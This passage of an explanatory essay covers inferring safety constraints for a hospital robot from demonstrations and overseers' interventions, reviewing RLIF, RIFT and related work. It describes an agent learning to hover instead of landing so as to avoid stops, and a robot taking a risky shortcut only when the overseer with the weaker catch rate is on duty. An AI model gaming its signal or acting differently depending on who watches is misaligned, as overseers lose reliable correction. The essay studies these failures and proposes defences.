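Separate sets clearly helped, but the swimmer and the walker still broke their constraints far too often for real use. The program also recovered when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the experts' runs in the first round.

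A truck and a car each obey their own constraints, but in the hospital all four overseers judge the same robot. It can't both pass a bed at half a metre for Ada and stay a metre away for Dev. Separate sets make sense when the groups govern different places, as when two wards have their own rules or a patient has a claim over their own bed, but they don't settle a dispute over the same bed. If the robot simply followed the constraints of whoever was on duty, it would pass close to a patient on Ada's shifts but not on Dev's.

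### Shared prohibitions with individual preferences

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that all experts obey the same prohibitions but have different tastes. Each group k has its own reward, and the chance that a member produces a particular run is

P(run) = exp(reward of the run to group k) / Z

if the run avoids every forbidden state, and zero otherwise. Z adds up the same exponential for all permitted runs, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

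The program fits the model by expectation-maximisation. It calculates the probability that each run came from each group, then updates the groups' sizes and preferences. Next, for each state that no expert visited, it calculates how much better the model would fit the runs if that state were forbidden. It adds the state that improves the fit most to the shared constraint set, and continues until the improvement falls below a threshold.

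A small example shows how this distinguishes a prohibition from a dislike. Suppose the model considers four routes equally attractive, but the experts used only three of them. The model gives each observed run a probability of 1/4. Forbidding the fourth route raises this to 1/3, which adds log(4/3), or 0.29, to the average log-likelihood of a run. If the model already gave the fourth route only a 1% chance because the experts disliked it, forbidding it would add only 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the program would forbid the route in the first case but not in the second, where dislike already explains why the experts avoided it.

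Shah and colleagues tested this on a grid with two types of expert, one that preferred walking on grass and one that preferred rocks. Water was off limits to both. On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert. Separating the experts probably explains little of this gain, because in another test across 50 sets of demonstrations, the same program's error was 0.0267 when it used one set of preferences for all experts and 0.0233 when it could use two.

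The program also forbade some harmless squares that neither expert had visited. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, explain that constraints learned from one task tend to forbid whatever the expert didn't do, even if it was safe. They address this by collecting demonstrations of several tasks in the same place. A household robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up, and demonstrations of more varied chores leave fewer harmless actions untried. Identifying the exact constraint could take as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, or 125 for a grid with 25 squares and five actions. Kim and colleagues therefore aim for an agent that is about as safe as the expert and earns at least as much reward, even if its constraint function isn't the true one.

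When overseers disagree, the way Shah and colleagues' method chooses candidate constraints matters more than these errors. A single visit by any expert removes a square from the candidates, so the program forbids only squares that every expert avoids. Ada's demonstrations would include close passes by beds, so the program would treat Dev's detours as a preference. The bedside dispute would then be settled in Ada's favour without anyone at the hospital having considered it.

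### What would change with stops

Unlike a demonstration, which shows where a person chooses to go, a stop shows how a person reacts to where the robot went. Sorting runs by route would therefore reveal patterns in the robot's behavior rather than the overseers' constraints. The program would have to compare how different overseers react to similar situations and account for the reactions that go unobserved because of the first stop.

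One advantage of stops over demonstrations is that they give the program no reason to forbid a square the robot never visited, whereas a square that no demonstrator visited looks suspicious. Individual tastes would be harder to learn from stops. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* shows that the information from a stop is local to the run in which it happens, so Ada's stops in the lobby and the basement don't reveal which route she would prefer.

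One untested adaptation would split the danger that each overseer sees into a shared part and a personal part:

danger to overseer j = shared danger + personal objection of j

Many splits fit equally well, so the program needs a rule for choosing one, such as minimizing the sum of the squared parts. Suppose everyone's stops imply a danger of 1 for a wet floor. The shared part is then 0.8, and each personal part is 0.2. For a close pass by a bed, Dev's stops imply a danger of 1 and the others' imply 0. The shared part is then 0.2, Dev's personal part is 0.8, and the other three personal parts are −0.2 each. The hospital could turn large shared parts into constraints and, after ruling out errors, put large personal parts to a vote.

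### Training an agent to avoid stops

Once the hospital has a constraint set, the robot must learn to act within it. Many methods skip the constraint set and train the agent directly to avoid stops. In *RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the agent a reward of −1 for the step before an intervention and 0 for every other step. This method doesn't require overseers to know how to do the job well. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, an agent that copies the driver learns to brake hard, while one that avoids interventions learns to stay out of such situations. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best methods that copy corrections.

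This works only if the timing of interventions reflects how well the agent is doing the task. Pronovost and colleagues give a geometric account of what happens when it doesn't. Suppose the hospital robot begins each run by choosing the lobby, the wards, the basement or waiting in the pharmacy. A policy is a list of four frequencies that add up to 1. All possible policies fill a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, and each of its four corners stands for always making the same choice. If the overseers stop the robot only in the lobby, the policies that never lead to a stop form the face opposite the lobby's corner. If they also stop it in the basement, only an edge of that face remains.

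The general result has the same shape. A policy's frequency d(s, a) is how often it takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The frequencies of all possible policies form a many-sided solid, D. The expected number of stops, counted in the same way, is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the policies with the fewest stops make up one flat face of the solid, which may be as small as an edge or a single corner:

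D_min = argmin over d in D of Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is the chance of a stop when the agent takes action a in state s, and argmin means the points where the sum is lowest. An action can lie off this face even if nobody would ever stop it. An example is turning into a passage that ends at a wet floor and is too narrow to turn round in.

The size of the face depends on how much information the stops provide about the task. If an overseer stops every departure from the best policy, the face is a single point, but if the overseer stops only one bad action, it contains almost every policy, including many useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues measure the face's size by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on it. If the lobby is worth 10 points, the wards 8, the basement 2 and waiting 0, forbidding only the lobby leaves rewards ranging from 0 to 8.

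### The lander that never lands

Pronovost and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently, to demonstrate the problem. The simulated overseer stopped the craft only when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground. This met its training objective, since hovering and landing both avoided stops and RLIF had no other reward to distinguish them.

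Their own method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), starts from a policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, usually from imitating demonstrations. It maximises the expected total of

−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π ‖ π₀)

over the run. The second term penalises departures from the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's choice probabilities in a state are from those of π₀, and ω is a small weight. RIFT therefore looks for the policy on the face that is most like the one it started with.

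In the hospital example, suppose the starting policy chooses the lobby 60% of the time, the wards 30%, the basement 8% and waiting 2%, and the overseers then forbid the lobby. RIFT keeps the remaining choices in their original proportions, at 75%, 20% and 5%, which earns 6.4 points on average. RLIF's training favours variety when rewards are equal, so it would choose each of the three a third of the time and earn 3.3.

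With informative stops, both methods did well. As the overseer tolerated worse actions before stopping the agent, RLIF deteriorated while RIFT kept improving on its starting policy. The researchers also corrupted the stops in Lunar Lander, with these success rates:

| Problem with the stops | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| Stops come 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops come 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
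| Overseer misses 80% of the moments that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Overseer misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| A good run has an 80% chance of a false stop | 47% | 92% |
| A good run has a 99% chance of a false stop | 59% | 61% |

False stops harmed RIFT more than missed stops, which only weaken the signal. A false stop ends the run, so the agent never sees what would have come after it.

RIFT depends on a useful starting policy. When the researchers started it from a policy trained only to avoid stops, which landed successfully almost half the time, RIFT hardly improved it. They also prove that no single way of choosing a policy from the face is best for every possible task. In a hospital, the starting policy would determine whatever the stops leave open, so whoever supplied the demonstrations would have a good deal of influence. For example, if only Ada drove the robot during the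 demonstrations, it would start with her habits around beds.

All the overseers in these tests were simulated, and most stopped the agent when its current action was sufficiently worse than the best one. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that learning methods ranked differently with a rule of this kind than with real people. RIFT's lead over RLIF is large enough that some of it would probably remain with human overseers, but nobody has tested this.

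The delivery robot is less likely than the lander to do nothing, because it earns a reward for deliveries and none for waiting. It could still learn to wait if the penalty for a stop were much larger than the reward for a delivery. The penalty can also be larger than the designers intended. When Pronovost and colleagues let a stop cancel all later reward, the agent learned to avoid stops even with the explicit penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by having the program estimate what would have followed if the run had continued. The hospital needs the same correction for stops unrelated to danger. Otherwise, the robot could learn to avoid those stops even if the log marks them as harmless.

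### Several overseers, and who is on duty

Pronovost and colleagues study one overseer at a time, so extending their result to several is reasoning and not a finding. If the overseers react independently, the chance that someone stops the robot is

φ = 1 − (1 − φ_Ada) × (1 − φ_Ben) × (1 − φ_Cleo) × (1 − φ_Dev)

As long as some behaviour never leads to a stop, the face contains only behaviours that none of the four would ever stop. Cleo's lapses don't change the face, because once the agent has had enough runs to learn from, a 50% chance of a stop rules out a behaviour as surely as an 84% chance does. But if Ben always stops the robot in a harmless situation, the face excludes that situation even if the other three never object. Adding an overseer can shrink the face but never enlarge it. This helps if it removes useless behaviour such as loitering, but hurts if it removes the best route.

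As objections accumulate, the agent may have no way left to avoid being stopped. Ada, Ben and Dev each object to two of the three routes to the laboratory, and every route has two opponents, so the robot can avoid stops only by waiting in the pharmacy. If somebody always stops a waiting robot too, the agent chooses whatever leads to the fewest stops. If Ada and Ben stop the robot on 90% of runs along a route they oppose, and Dev on 60%, the chance of a stop is 96% in the lobby, 96% past the wards and 99% in the basement. The robot would avoid the basement only because Ada and Ben, who both oppose that route, press the button more reliably than Dev.

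A robot that can tell who is on duty may also learn what each person fails to stop. Suppose it loses 1 point whenever it is stopped, and a risky short cut gains it 0.7 points on average before stops are subtracted. The short cut then loses 0.14 points on average with Ada's 84% hit rate but gains 0.2 with Cleo's 50%. Ordinary training would therefore produce a robot that takes the short cut only on Cleo's shifts, without any plan to deceive anyone. Qiao and colleagues' third step would make this worse if the hospital used it with one type per overseer, because it rewards the robot for behaving differently for each type.

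Leaving the roster out of the robot's inputs is a sensible start, but the time of day or a voice over the intercom could still reveal who is watching. A stronger protection is to penalise the robot for estimated danger instead of for each stop. The estimate draws on everyone's stops and corrects for their lapses, so the short cut carries the same penalty whoever is on duty. The hospital should also compare the robot's behaviour in similar situations on different shifts. If it drives closer to stairwells when Cleo is watching, something in its inputs still reveals that she is on duty.

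### Why a wrong prohibition lasts

Someone will probably stop a robot that wrongly treats a dangerous corridor as safe, but a robot that wrongly avoids a safe corridor never collects the evidence that would correct it, so needless prohibitions build up. Suppose each visit to a safe corridor has a 2% chance of a false stop, and the robot gives up a corridor for good after one stop. After 50 visits to each, it will have abandoned about 64% of its safe corridors. Requiring more stops only slows the buildup. If the robot gives up a corridor after two stops, it will have abandoned about 26% of its safe corridors after 50 visits to each and 91% after 200.

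Graded costs make a prohibition less absolute. Liu and colleagues distinguish hard from soft constraints by their budgets. Under a hard constraint the agent must keep the cost at its minimum, usually zero, while under a soft one the expected cost must stay within a limit ε. If a visit to a corridor costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per run, the robot may use the corridor on one run in ten, and these visits continue to produce evidence about it. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) introduced a way to learn soft constraints from demonstrations, but only one at a time and with a known reward. Soft constraints are unsuitable for severe harm because they can permit it occasionally. If a fall down the stairs costs 1,000 and the budget is 1 per run, the constraint permits a fall every thousand runs.

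A record of whose stops support each constraint lets the hospital correct an error without sending the robot back. If a camera turns out to have made dry floors look wet, the hospital can withdraw every stop that relied on it and recalculate the constraints. A neural network has to be retrained without those stops, because no single part of it corresponds to one prohibition. The record also shows when a constraint rests entirely on one person, but it helps only with errors that somebody discovers.

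The hospital could extend *expiry dates* from temporary bans to every prohibition, which would remove mistaken ones that nobody has noticed. But expiry alone would also lift the correct prohibitions and bring back real dangers. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest something similar to speed up training. An agent first learns with some states closed off and then continues in the full environment, perhaps as the designers open it gradually. Reopening states unsupervised is fine in a simulator, but a hospital needs someone to watch when a corridor reopens.

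*Supervised retesting* is the only one of the four that deliberately collects the missing evidence. It also takes the most work, and how much depends on who watches. After a stop by Ada, the chance that a situation is dangerous is 37%. If each quiet pass counts as independent evidence, bringing that chance below 1% takes three passes with Ada watching, or seven with Cleo. Both counts are probably too low, because someone who overlooks a hazard once may overlook it again. The passes should also match the conditions of the original stop, since a floor that is wet only after the morning cleaning will look safe all afternoon. If the robot crawls past with a nurse beside it, the test shows only that doing so is safe, so later passes should come closer to normal speed.

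These remedies work best together. The hospital can use soft penalties for scuffed walls and delays, and keep hard bans for stairwells. Each ban can have an expiry date that triggers a retest rather than automatically reopening the route. The hospital can use its record of who objected to decide who should attend the retest. If Ada watched a hundred passes by a patient's bed and never issued a stop, that would not be evidence against Dev's objection, because Ada never thought such a pass called for one.
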